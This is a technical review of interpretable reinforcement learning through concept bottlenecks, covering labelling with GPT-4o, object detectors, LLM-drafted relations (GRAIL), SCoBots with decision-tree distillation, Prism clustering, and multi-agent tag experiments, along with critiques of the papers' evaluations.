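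Pong shows most clearly why reward is a poor check on concept accuracy. With 1,000 labels, LICORICE reached 99% of the maximum reward, although 65% of its concept values were wrong. Another 4,000 labels reduced the error to 24%, with almost no reward left to gain. The error measure is strict, because a value in Pong must be exactly right among as many as 704 possibilities, whereas Boxing allows an error of five pixels either way. Many of the wrong values in Pong may therefore be harmless near misses, but the reward can't be used to tell whether they are.

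Interventions provide some evidence that f uses the concepts as labelled. When Ye and colleagues corrupted the predictions in four environments, for instance by changing each discrete value with a probability of 20%, reward fell sharply. They then restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with the concept that helped most on its own, and reward rose again. In one DoorKey example, correcting only the value for whether the door was open changed the agent's action. However, these errors were artificial and random. A real predictor tends to fail repeatedly on the same difficult frames, and f may have learned to compensate for those failures, in which case correcting them would help less.

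### Labels from GPT-4o

If people are too slow, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could label the frames. Ye and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, giving it the frames and detailed instructions for reporting each concept. They used the same budgets as before.

| Environment | GPT-4o's labelling error | Concept predictor's error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6% |
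| DoorKey | 0.30 | 0.31 | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.13 | 0.13 | 88% |
| Boxing | about 0.8 | 0.98 | 22% |
| Pong | 0.87 | about 0.7 | 13% |

GPT-4o's labels were usable on the two small grids but not in the other three environments. Even on the grids, they worked less well than true labels. In DoorKey, 300 GPT-4o labels gave 83% of the maximum reward, while 200 true labels gave 93%.

GPT-4o's error rate varied a lot between concepts. On the three-by-three grid of DynamicObstacles, it got the agent's row or column wrong only 3% to 4% of the time, but it misread the direction the agent was facing in 20% of frames. In DoorKey, it was wrong about whether the door was open in 38% of frames, which is not much better than chance. In Pong, it gave the wrong ball coordinates at least 98% of the time.

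In PixelCartPole, Ye and colleagues blame the velocities, which require comparing several frames, and describe the errors for the cart's position and the pole's angle as small. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of about 0.1. That is small for the cart's position, which ranges from −2.4 to 2.4, but large for the pole's angle, which ranges only from about −0.21 to 0.21. An error of 0.1 can easily make a pole that leans left appear to lean right, so the agent may have lacked accurate values for the angle as well as the velocities.

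More labels did not reliably help. In Boxing, tripling the budget from 1,000 to 3,000 lowered the reward from 34% to 22%.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may label these frames far more accurately, so its error rates are not a limit on automatic labelling. A subtler problem would remain with any annotator that makes systematic mistakes, because the predictor can learn them. In the first three rows of the table, the predictor's error is almost identical to GPT-4o's. In DoorKey, the doors that GPT-4o labelled open were often closed, and a predictor trained on those labels learns the same mistake. The action selector then trains on the predictor's values and may adapt to their errors. Suppose that GPT-4o regularly labels an open door "closed" when the agent stands in the doorway. The selector could learn to walk on when it gets "closed" in that position, and a person who corrected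 the value to "open" might make the agent behave worse. The interventions described above used random noise, so they do not rule this out.

### Object detectors

A detector can learn to find objects in raw frames without labels. The SCoBots of Delfosse and colleagues compute their concepts from object positions, which OCAtari reads from the game's memory. Delfosse and colleagues tested these agents with artificial detector noise, but *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) replaces the memory readout with a trained detector.

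The detector learns by compressing each frame into a background and a set of objects, then reconstructing the frame from them. Additional loss terms use motion to locate objects and push the detector to represent an object similarly from one frame to the next. A clustering step then sorts the objects into classes, such as ball and paddle, and a simple tracker matches them across frames to compute their speeds. PPO trains a neural action selector on the resulting relations, and a separate algorithm converts that network into if-then rules.

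The table shows how much using the detector lowered scores. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and the maximum Boxing score is 100. Each figure is an average over only five episodes.

| Game and action selector | Objects from memory | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, neural network | 19.0 | 16.8 |
| Pong, rules | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Boxing, neural network | 93.0 | 65.0 |
| Boxing, rules | 91.2 | 51.8 |

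For comparison, an ordinary PPO agent that plays from images scores 16.4 in Pong and 90.3 in Boxing. The detector was therefore good enough for Pong but lost about a third of the score in Boxing. That Pong result came from agents with a reduced set of concepts and two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, the score with the learned detector fell to −1.0, compared with 14.6 with objects from memory. A larger network may compensate for the detector's mistakes, but it also makes the policy harder to follow.

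Different detection errors distort the concept values in different ways. In Skiing, the detector labelled many trees as the player. Grandien and colleagues did not train a policy on this game, but a tree in the player's place would corrupt every concept that refers to the player. It could also change which tree counts as the nearest, because the system ranks objects by their distance to a key object such as the player. In Pong, the detector often missed the ball. The system gives a missing object the value zero, which a person looking at the concept values could mistake for a real position.

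This detector is trained without reward, so reward cannot change the meaning of "ball" to suit the policy. The concept's values can still be wrong when the detector makes mistakes. The detector also needs suitable training images, which Grandien and colleagues collected with a random agent. In a game where some objects appear only after the agent has made progress, a random agent would never collect images of them. LICORICE avoids this problem by collecting new frames as the policy improves.

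The rules could also be hard to read. Grandien and colleagues report that the algorithm produced many rules with long conditions, and that several rules recommending different actions could apply to the same frame.

### When training rewrites a word

Even with perfect object positions, someone has to define the relations between the objects. The right definition of "left of" depends on the game. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders between platforms, being to the left of a ladder is useful only if the player is on the same platform as the ladder. In Seaquest, a submarine game, height makes no difference.

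Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, have a language model write a first draft of each relation and then let training adjust it. Their agent acts on logical rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". The term "left of" stands for a small neural network that receives the horizontal and vertical offset between two objects and returns a truth value between 0 and 1. Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-4o writes a short Python function for the same relation. During training, the loss has two parts:

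loss = PPO loss + w × (1 − κt/T) × alignment loss

The alignment loss uses cross-entropy to compare the network with the draft at 49 × 49 offsets. If the draft gives 1 at an offset and the network gives 0.9, that offset adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the sum before averaging. If the network gives 0.1, it adds about 2.3. The weight w sets how strongly the draft influences the network, t is the current training step and T is the last one. With κ = 1, this influence falls steadily to zero by the end of training, and with κ = 0 it stays constant.

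Shindo and colleagues first trained the relations in simplified games without enemies, where the agent received reward only for major achievements, such as reaching the joey at the top in Kangaroo. The scores below are averages over three seeds, except for the expert row, which comes from an earlier paper.

| Source of the relations | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o's drafts, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
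| Claude's drafts, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Training on reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| Training with GPT-4o's drafts | 3,540 | 874 |
| Training with Claude's drafts | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, neither the drafts nor the reward was enough on its own, but together they nearly matched the experts. In Seaquest, reward alone did about as well as anything else, so a good score there doesn't guarantee that "left of" has kept its meaning.

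Training can change what a relation such as "left of" means, sometimes for the better. In Kangaroo, the trained relation covers a horizontal band along the ladder's platform, which is what a player would mean. In Skiing, "left of the flag" came to mean to the left of a flag and slightly uphill from it, because a skier has to steer before reaching the flag. That meaning makes sense for the agent, but a person who read only the words would not guess it.

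Other changes are errors. In some runs on Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" was also true for a ladder on a different platform. "On the ladder" was biased towards the top platform, even for ladders lower down, and Shindo and colleagues suspect that the large reward for reaching the top caused this. They found that such errors typically arise when w is too small. But in Kangaroo, agents reached more goals as the relations moved away from the drafts, so a designer cannot simply make w large.

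This happens because the reward affects a relation only through the rules that contain it. If "left of the ladder" appears in a rule for going right, training raises its truth value wherever going right is rewarded. Unless something prevents this, the relation's meaning drifts from a description of the scene towards "going right is a good idea here". A person who reads "the player is left of the ladder, so it goes right" would then learn only that the agent went right because going right had been rewarded.

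This drift is unusually easy to catch in GRAIL because each relation depends on only two numbers. A person can plot a relation as a heat map and see its entire behaviour, which is how the errors were found.

For the full games, which include enemies, Shindo and colleagues froze the relations and added a second policy that acts directly on pixels. The final agent blends the two policies, so it is no longer a concept bottleneck policy. In the full version of Kangaroo, the agent trained with Claude's drafts earned the highest return, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 times for the agent with expert relations. In Seaquest, the agent with expert relations had the highest return but never rescued all six divers, while the agent trained with GPT-4o's drafts did so about once per episode. Neither the return nor the source of the relations predicted which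 agent would pursue the intended goal.

### Rules in plain language

One way to preserve the meaning of words is to keep the language model fixed and train only the choice between its sentences. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this for decisions about scarce resources, such as when to issue one of a limited number of heat warnings.

At each step, the system describes the state in words, and a language model writes several candidate rules. One example is to issue a warning when the heat index is above 105 °F and at least three warnings remain. A small network trained by reinforcement learning compares the state with the candidates and picks one. The language model then turns the chosen rule into an action and an explanation. The network's reward combines the result in the environment with a score that a language model gives the rule, based partly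 on whether someone could predict the best action from it. Tec and colleagues report that the system's decisions were competitive with deep reinforcement learning and that people surveyed rated its explanations more highly.

Training does not change the language model, so "the heat index is above 105" means the same thing afterwards. But the rule may not fully explain the action. In the basic language-model policy that the method extends, the model chooses the action from the rule, its own earlier reasoning and the full description of the state, so it could issue a warning for a reason that the rule leaves out. The network that picks the rule also takes the whole state as input. It might pick the 105-degree rule more often on Saturdays because warnings happen to earn more reward then, even though the text of the rule does not mention Saturdays.

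Researchers could intervene on the chosen rule to test whether it constrains the action. They would keep the state fixed, replace the rule with one that recommends the opposite, and check whether the action changes. To detect the hidden preference for Saturdays, they would instead need to compare the chosen rules across many states.

The score from the language model needs similar care. Tec and colleagues acknowledge that a model cannot fully replace human judgement here. A network trained on this score will learn to choose rules that the language model rates as complete, which may not be the ones that best describe the decision.

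### Labels as hints

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) expect errors in the labels and designed Concept-Driven Exploration (CDE) to account for them. CDE trains robot arms using images from a wrist camera. Given a task such as opening a microwave door, a language model names the relevant object, here the door handle. A vision model then marks the object's pixels, and this mask serves as the concept.

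The policy encodes the camera image as a vector of numbers, and a separate part of the network has to reconstruct the mask from that vector, which pushes the vector to carry information about the object. The reconstruction error also serves as an extra reward, which encourages the arm to find views of the object whose masks the network cannot yet reconstruct. Because the policy never receives the mask as an input, the robot does not need the vision model after training.

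The vision model's masks were often very poor. Mao and colleagues scored them by dividing the area shared by the mask and the real object by the total area the two cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. The average was 0.91 for lifting a block but 0.23 for the microwave, 0.17 for a cabinet and 0.007 for a stove knob, which the model practically never found. CDE still outperformed every alternative on the knob task with these masks. In a separate test with artificial noise, CDE succeeded at least 70% of the time on every task with masks that were only 25% accurate. An agent that received the same masks as an input succeeded only 30% of the time on one task.

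This robustness is useful for a robot, but it is also a reason to doubt that the masks explain the policy's behavior, because the policy can tolerate a wrong mask only if it does not depend much on the mask being right. The vector that controls the arm has no labels and can carry any information in the image, much like a residual that determines the whole policy. The network's reconstructed mask for "knob" could therefore highlight the wrong part of the kitchen while the arm turns the knob correctly.

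One of the comparison agents shows the opposite danger. It received the mask as an input and earned extra reward for every pixel the mask contained. Mao and colleagues found that it tended to stay close to the object, where the mask was largest, instead of doing the task. This could happen even with a perfectly accurate mask.

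## Building a policy on objects and relations

Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, choose their actions from relations between objects, such as the distance between a skier and a flag. Delfosse and colleagues defined these relations by hand and kept them fixed, so training on reward cannot change the meaning of "distance" the way it changed "left of" in GRAIL. They wanted an agent that scores as well as an ordinary deep network and makes decisions a person can follow from the objects on the screen to the chosen action.

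### From objects to an action

A SCoBot applies three functions in order:

state → ω → objects → μ → relations → ρ → action

The *object extractor* ω lists each object in the latest frames with its class, current and previous position, size, orientation and main colour. The *relation extractor* μ applies a fixed list of functions to those objects, and the *action selector* ρ uses the results to choose an action. ω and μ form the concept predictor g, and ρ serves as f.

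| Relation | What μ computes |
|---|---|
| Distance | The horizontal, vertical or straight-line gap between two objects |
| Speed, velocity | How far an object moved in the last step, without or with its direction |
| Trajectory | The point on one object's path that is closest to another object |
| Centre | The midpoint of the shortest line between two objects |
| Colour | The name of an object's colour |
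| Nearest k | A filter that keeps only the k objects closest to the player |

In Pong, for example, μ subtracts the ball's height from the paddle's to get the vertical distance between them. If the ball was three pixels further left one step ago, its horizontal velocity is 3 pixels per step. μ can also pass on an object's properties unchanged, for games in which a property such as height matters by itself. Delfosse and colleagues call this a "residual link", but it carries only named quantities, unlike the unlabelled residual that Zabounidis and colleagues used.

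PPO trains only the action selector ρ, a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, so gradients from the reward never reach ω or μ and cannot corrupt the concept values. In the main experiments, ω reads the objects from the game's memory through OCAtari, so these values are almost always correct. The action selector can still misuse a correct value, as it did in Pong, where the agent followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

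The number of relations grows quickly with the number of objects. Three objects form 3 pairs, but 20 objects form 190, and μ computes several relations for each pair. Delfosse and colleagues therefore trained two versions of their SCoBots agents. The "unguided" version receives every concept. For the "guided" version, they pruned the concepts they considered unimportant, and in some games they also added reward terms. Pruning cut the average training time from about 12.5 hours to 7.6, and in Seaquest from 25 hours to 9. The deep agents took 10.8 hours on average, so only the guided SCoBots trained faster than they did.

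### Copying the network into a tree

Named inputs alone do not make ρ readable, because each hidden unit in the network takes a weighted sum of all the concepts. Delfosse and colleagues therefore copy the trained network's behaviour into a decision tree. Each branch compares one concept with a threshold, and each path ends in an action.

They cite a proof that networks of this type are equivalent to decision trees. But an exact tree may have to branch on whether each of the 128 hidden units is active, and those tests would again involve weighted sums. SCoBots use an approximate method instead, called VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works as follows:

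1. The trained network plays the game, and VIPER records the states and the network's actions.
2. VIPER samples from the recorded states, favouring the important ones, and fits a tree that predicts the network's action.
3. The tree plays the game. VIPER records the states it reaches and adds the action that the network would have taken in each.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat on the growing collection, and VIPER keeps the best tree.

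The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to situations that the network rarely enters. If the tree lets the paddle drift too low, for example, it needs to learn how the network would recover from there.

*Important* has a precise meaning here. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, gives the sampling weight of a state as

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

VIPER weights each state by the difference between V(s), the network's estimate of the return from that state, and its estimate of the return after the worst action. Suppose the ball is about to arrive, with Q(s, up) = 0.6 and Q(s, down) = −0.5. If V(s) is the value of the better action, the weight is 1.1. While the ball is moving away, the two values might be 0.41 and 0.40, which gives a weight of 0.01. VIPER would then sample the first state 110 times as often as the second.

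Policy-gradient methods such as PPO do not learn Q-values, so Bastani and colleagues replace Q(s, a) with the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the action. If the network chooses "up" with probability 0.9 and "down" with 0.1, the weight is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2. If both have probability 0.5, the weight is zero. This weight measures how much more likely the network is to choose one action than another, which may differ from how much a mistake would reduce the agent's return.

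The weighting helps keep trees small. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those from DAGGER, the older method it builds on, but that better trade-offs between size and performance exist. A good small tree may also not exist for a given network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that VIPER produces poor policies when a tree cannot approximate the original policy well.

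The tree explains its own actions exactly, but the network's only approximately. The explanation is therefore reliable only if the tree itself plays the game. If the network plays instead, the two may disagree in the unusual states that a person most wants to understand.

### One decision on the ski slope

In Skiing, the player goes downhill and must pass between pairs of flags. Delfosse and colleagues trace one decision in which the tree selects "right" because the signed horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. A positive distance presumably means the flag is to the skier's right.

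Suppose the skier is at horizontal position 60 and the left flag is at 82. Then ω outputs the two positions, μ subtracts them to get 22, and ρ steers right because 22 is greater than 15. This makes sense, since a skier to the left of the left flag is outside the gate. If the distance had been 12, the tree would have taken the other branch.

People usually inspect a deep agent with an importance map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the network's output. A map could show that the flag matters in this frame, but not that the agent steers right when the flag is more than 15 pixels away. The decision tree shows the quantity, the threshold and the action, and a person can object to any of them.

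This example comes from a guided agent, which earned extra reward for speed and for progress towards the flags. Without the extra reward, SCoBots scored worse than random play in Skiing, so the bottleneck alone did not lead the agent to learn the sensible rule shown in the tree.

A single path also covers only the states that pass the same tests. To predict the agent's behaviour in general, a person has to read the whole tree, and a deep tree can be harder to follow than a small network. Delfosse and colleagues mention shallower trees as future work.

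### Scores on nine games

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and ordinary deep agents with PPO for 20 million frames on each of nine Atari games. They used three training seeds and kept the checkpoint from each that scored best during training. Each checkpoint then played five episodes in each of four test environments, so every average covers 60 episodes.

The table shows raw game scores. The first three result columns use v5, the current version of the Atari environments. The "Deep, v4" column gives scores for the same type of deep agent on the older version.

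| Game | Unguided SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Deep agent | Deep, v4 | Random | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 51.4 | 23.1 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
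| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as deep agents in all nine games and slightly better in five (Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis). The unguided results on v5 are consistent with this, apart from a negligible gap in Freeway. The guided agents also match or beat the deep agents in most games, but not in Boxing.

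The deep agents, however, were weak baselines in some of these games. Delfosse and colleagues describe these agents as "overall slightly worse" than published PPO agents, but the v4 agent scored 17 times as much as the v5 agent in Kangaroo and five times as much in Asterix. Both v4 scores are far above any score SCoBots achieved on v5.

Unlike v4, the v5 environment ignores the agent's new action 25% of the time and repeats the previous one, and each action lasts five frames instead of four. Delfosse and colleagues also trained the v5 agents on raw rewards and the v4 agents on *clipped* rewards, so a large reward counted for no more than a small one when training the v4 agents.

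Clipping may explain much of the gap. In Pong and Freeway, the agent gains or loses one point at a time, so clipping makes no difference, and the deep agents did about as well on v5 as on v4. In Kangaroo and Asterix, single events are worth 50 points or more, and the v5 agents did far worse. Large raw rewards can destabilise the critic, especially with default settings tuned for clipped rewards. SCoBots also trained on raw rewards, but with an initial learning rate four times as high as the deep agents'. No experiment has tested these causes separately, and Bowling is a counterexample, since the deep agent scored twice as much on v5 as on v4.

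A direct comparison would need SCoBots trained on v4, or deep agents trained on v5 with settings tuned for raw rewards. Until someone makes that comparison, the claim that SCoBots match deep agents holds only for deep agents trained on v5 with default settings.

SCoBots also had the advantage of receiving exact object positions from the game's memory, while the deep agents had to learn to find the ball and the paddles from pixels within the same 20 million frames. Matching a deep agent under these conditions shows that the named relations contain enough information to play at that level, but not how well a SCoBot would play if it also had to learn to detect objects. When Grandien and colleagues used a learned detector, Boxing scores fell by about a third.

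Similar scores can also mean that both agents play badly. In Seaquest, the unguided SCoBots have a human-normalised score of 100 × (1,055 − 68) / (20,182 − 68), or about 5%, and the deep agents score 4%. Guidance raised the SCoBots' score to only 12%. In Boxing, the human score is just 4.3, so the measure is inflated and the unguided SCoBots reach about 2,300%.

In Skiing, the unguided SCoBots and the deep agents have the same average score and the same standard deviation of 10,333 points across runs. Policies that reacted to the slope would be unlikely to match so exactly. Both may have learned to repeat a single action, in which case their equal scores can't be used to judge the effect of the bottleneck.

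The SCoBot scores in the table are those of the decision trees, the readable version of the policy. Delfosse and colleagues also compare the trees with the neural versions of the same agents, which shows how much using the readable policy lowers the score in each game.

### Pruning can remove something useful

The guided agents provide an informal test of how well experts choose concepts. In Boxing, Delfosse and colleagues pruned speed, velocity and the objects' previous positions, so the agent could see where the two boxers were but not how they were moving. Its score fell from 97 to 69. Losing the movement information is a likely cause, though the researchers did not restore these concepts one at a time to check.

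In Seaquest, by contrast, the guided agent scored more than twice as much as the unguided agent despite having no relations. The list of pruned concepts shows that it had only object properties, such as position and orientation. With many fish, divers and submarines on the screen, the full set of relations may have been too large for the small network to learn from in 20 million frames.

Extra concepts never lower the best return an agent can reach, but they can lower the return it actually reaches when training is limited. The two games show that an expert's pruning can either raise or lower the return the agent reaches, and it would be hard to predict which from the concept list alone.

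### What happens with noise or without relations

Real object detectors make mistakes, so Delfosse and colleagues also trained SCoBots on object positions with added errors. They deleted each object with a probability of 5% and shifted the remaining ones at random, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. This noticeably lowered the score only in Kangaroo.

Noise has a larger effect on relations than on single objects. If the errors are independent, both objects in a pair are detected only 0.95² ≈ 90% of the time, and the error in their distance has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 pixels. If a skier is 20 pixels from a flag, the measured distance falls below the 15-pixel threshold about 12% of the time. One wrong step may do little harm, since the next measurement will probably be right and the agent can correct its course.

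That is also why the test is optimistic. A real detector can fail repeatedly on the same object, as Grandien and colleagues found with the ball in Pong, and the agent has no better measurement to wait for. Delfosse and colleagues ran this test on the neural version of ρ, and a tree might cope less well because a small error near a threshold can change which branch it takes.

Another test removed the relations and left only the properties of individual objects. The neural version's scores changed significantly in only one game, Seaquest, but the trees got worse in six of the nine games.

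A neural network can compute a missing relation, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, by subtracting one height from the other. A decision tree compares one value at a time with a fixed threshold, so it has to approximate the subtraction. In Pong, the paddle's vertical position ranges from 34 to 190. To compare it with the ball's position to within about 8 pixels, a tree would have to divide this range into about 20 strips and test the ball's height separately in each. If the vertical distance is included as a concept, the tree needs only one test.

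This result complicates inspection of the agent. If a neural action selector can compute its own relations from object positions, a list of the relations it receives does not show which ones it uses. It could ignore the supplied distance between the ball and the paddle and compute an unnamed combination instead. The tree is less able to do this, which is a reason to accept some loss in score for it.

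### Mazes and platforms

The relations in SCoBots describe open space well, but Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that these relations do not cover mazes and platforms. In MsPacman, a ghost may be 10 pixels away in a straight line but on the other side of a wall, with the shortest route to it 100 pixels long. The straight-line distance would make the ghost look dangerous when it is not.

If the maze never changes, an agent that also receives absolute positions could in principle learn where the walls are. But a tree would need many tests to encode them, and a person reading those tests would see coordinates instead of the idea "there is a wall in the way". Delfosse and colleagues suggest adding path-finding algorithms such as A*, which compute the shortest route around obstacles. The length of that route could then be another concept. Kangaroo has the same problem, since the ladder to a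 higher platform may be in the opposite direction.

These cases also show that no single list of concepts works for all games. Delfosse and colleagues pruned colour in all nine games they tested, but a MsPacman agent needs colour to distinguish dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones.

### Concepts found or added after training

SCoBots require someone to name the relations in advance. An alternative is to train an ordinary agent and look for concepts in the features it has learned. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) shows why this might work. It describes a network trained on the game CoinRun. Compressing the network's internal activity with matrix factorisation revealed features that detect objects in the game. A person could use these features to study individual failures, including one in which an obstacle was briefly hidden from view. However, the policy was not limited to these features,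 so the agent could also act on information they left out.

*Prism* turns discovered features into a bottleneck. It trains an agent to play Go on a 7 × 7 board, freezes the part of the network that encodes the board as 128 numbers, and groups the encoded positions into 64 unnamed clusters, which serve as the concepts. A new policy then receives only the index of the cluster closest to the current position.

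The policy's high win rate on Go is weak evidence that its 64 clusters capture Go strategy, because its opponent, the GnuGo program, is easy to exploit on such a small board. The policy won 99.1% of its games, compared with 98.5% for the original PPO agent, so the bottleneck did not seem to reduce performance. But another agent in the same experiments placed every position it met in a single cluster, so its policy always had the same preferred action, and it still won 98% of its games.

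The same pipeline failed on the Atari game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The PPO agent's reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as random play. *Prism* attributes this to the need for continuous tracking, since frames in the same cluster can require opposite movements depending on the ball's velocity. SCoBots avoid this problem in similar games by passing distances and velocities to the policy as numbers. The clusters may also have reflected whatever varied most in the features, such as the pattern of remaining bricks, even if it had little to do with where the paddle should go.

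*Prism* also includes an intervention test, in which replacing the cluster number with another changed the action in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. The cluster number is the policy's only input, so the policy must depend on it unless it always plays the same move. The test measures how often different clusters lead to different moves, but not whether a cluster corresponds to anything a Go player would recognise.

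The clusters also changed with the clustering algorithm's random seed. Groupings from different seeds scored 0.214 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. A person who studied 50 positions from one cluster and named it "defending a corner" might find those positions spread over several clusters in the next run.

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) instead uses distillation, in which a second policy (the "student") learns to imitate a trained one (the "teacher"). Requiring the student to act through concepts can produce a readable policy without retraining the teacher. VIPER similarly copies a SCoBot's network into a decision tree, but there the teacher already works from the same concepts as the tree.

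When the teacher works from pixels, the concepts limit how closely any student can imitate it. Suppose that in all the frames with a certain set of concept values, the teacher goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, depending on something the concepts do not describe. A student that picks one action for these values can agree with the teacher in at most 60% of those frames. This failure shows that the teacher uses information missing from the list of concepts.

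Close agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose a CoinRun teacher has learned to run to the end wall, and its student's only concept is the direction of the coin. On the training levels, the coin is always next to the wall, so the student can imitate the teacher perfectly with the rule "go towards the coin". A person who reads this rule would conclude that the teacher's goal is the coin. If the coin were placed elsewhere, the student would go to it, but the teacher would still run to the wall.

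This is a problem if the teacher stays in use, because the student's rule is a false explanation of the teacher's behavior. If the student replaces the teacher, distillation has removed the shortcut, but only because the list happened to leave out the wall. Clusters from the teacher's own features would be less likely to leave it out, but a person would have to name them by looking at examples, and in the training levels every example with the wall would also contain the coin.

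## Training teams of agents through concepts

When an agent plays alone, a wrong concept value mainly affects its own next action, but in a team it also changes the situation every other agent faces. Suppose two robots guard a goal against two attackers, and one robot's predictor outputs the wrong attacker as its target. Both robots may then chase the same attacker, leaving the other attacker a clear path.

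Such errors add up quickly in a team. Zabounidis and colleagues trained policies for a game of tag between two teams, and in the five-against-five version their best policy predicted the wrong target 13% of the time. If these errors were independent, all five defenders would have the right target only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). But the defenders all run copies of the same network, so their errors may well coincide. All five would then be right more often, but several would also be wrong at once more often.

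It is hard to tell from a team's reward how the team earned it. Two agents may be coordinating or working independently, or one may be doing all the work while the other stands still. Concept bottlenecks offer a way to tell these cases apart, because a person can overwrite what one agent's network predicts about another agent and see whether the team's performance drops.

### Adding concepts to a team policy

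Zabounidis and colleagues used multi-agent PPO, which trains one policy network and one critic for the whole team. During play, each agent runs its own copy of the policy on its own observation z. The network encodes z as a vector x, using a recurrent layer that carries information over from earlier steps. Two parallel layers then read x:

π(z) = f(c(x), r(x))

The concept layer c has labelled outputs, and the optional residual layer r has unlabelled ones. The critic also works from these outputs.

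Zabounidis and colleagues trained all the layers jointly by adding a concept loss, with a weight of 10, to the PPO loss. The concept loss is squared error for numeric concepts and *focal loss* for categorical ones. Focal loss is a version of cross-entropy that puts more weight on examples the network predicts poorly, which helps with rare categories.

A residual could simply duplicate the concepts, and then f could ignore the labelled values. To discourage this, Zabounidis and colleagues *whiten* the two layers' outputs, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated with one another:

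X′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (X − μ)

X holds the outputs for a batch of observations, and μ holds their averages. D and Λ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. For example, if a concept c and a residual unit r both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, whitening replaces r with 1.49r − 0.75c and c with 1.49c − 0.75r. The two new values are uncorrelated, but the new residual still has a correlation of about 0.45 with the old c. The concept output also now contains some of the residual, so the concept loss has to move it back towards its label.

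Whitening also makes the concepts uncorrelated, which conflicts with accuracy when their true values are correlated, as "an opponent is within range" and "distance to the opponent" are. The conflict was milder in practice because Zabounidis and colleagues ran only two steps of an iterative approximation of whitening. More steps tended to destabilise training.

Even complete whitening can leave nonlinear dependence between the concepts and the residual. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* that correlation measures only linear dependence. For example, if an opponent is equally likely to be at a given angle to the robot's left or right, the signed angle is uncorrelated with its square, but a residual unit that holds the square still reveals how far the robot is from facing that opponent.

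### The tag game

In the tag game, the attackers win if any of them reaches a goal, and the defenders win if they tag every attacker or time runs out. An agent can tag an opponent that is close by and in front of it, which removes that opponent from play. Only the defenders learn. The attackers follow one of three scripts, with some noise: approach along the left, approach along the right, or move at random.

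Zabounidis and colleagues chose five concepts:

- *Range*: whether each opponent is close enough to tag and in front of the agent.
- *Strategy*: which of the three scripts the attackers are following.
- *Target*: which opponent to chase. This starts as the nearest one and changes only after someone tags it, so that the agent does not keep switching.
- *Orientation*: the angle to each opponent.
- *Position*: the distance to each opponent.

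The agents observe the positions, velocities and orientations of all agents directly rather than through images, so the concept layer only needs some geometry to compute Range, Orientation and Position. Target is an unusual concept because its label contains tactical advice as well as a description of the scene.

The policy without a residual used all five concepts, which take up 13 outputs for teams of two robots and 28 for teams of five. The policy with a residual used only Range, Strategy and Target, plus 23 to 78 unlabelled numbers. The baseline had no concepts and 128 unlabelled numbers.

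The table gives the share of games that the defenders won. "Corrected" means a program replaced every wrong concept value with the true one at every step. The simulated figures come from two training seeds with 100 episodes each, and the figures for real robots come from 20 episodes.

| Game | Without residual | Corrected | With residual | Corrected | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 2 v 2 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
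| Simulated, 3 v 3 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Simulated, 5 v 5 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Real robots, 2 v 2 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

In simulation, the policy without a residual won significantly more often than the other two at every team size. However, the significance test accounts only for variation between episodes, and two seeds are too few to estimate reliably how much training runs differ. The win rate of the policy with a residual had a standard deviation of 0.35 in the smallest game, which means that one run won roughly 80% of its games and the other roughly 20%. With five robots per team, this policy failed to learn and did no better than the baseline.

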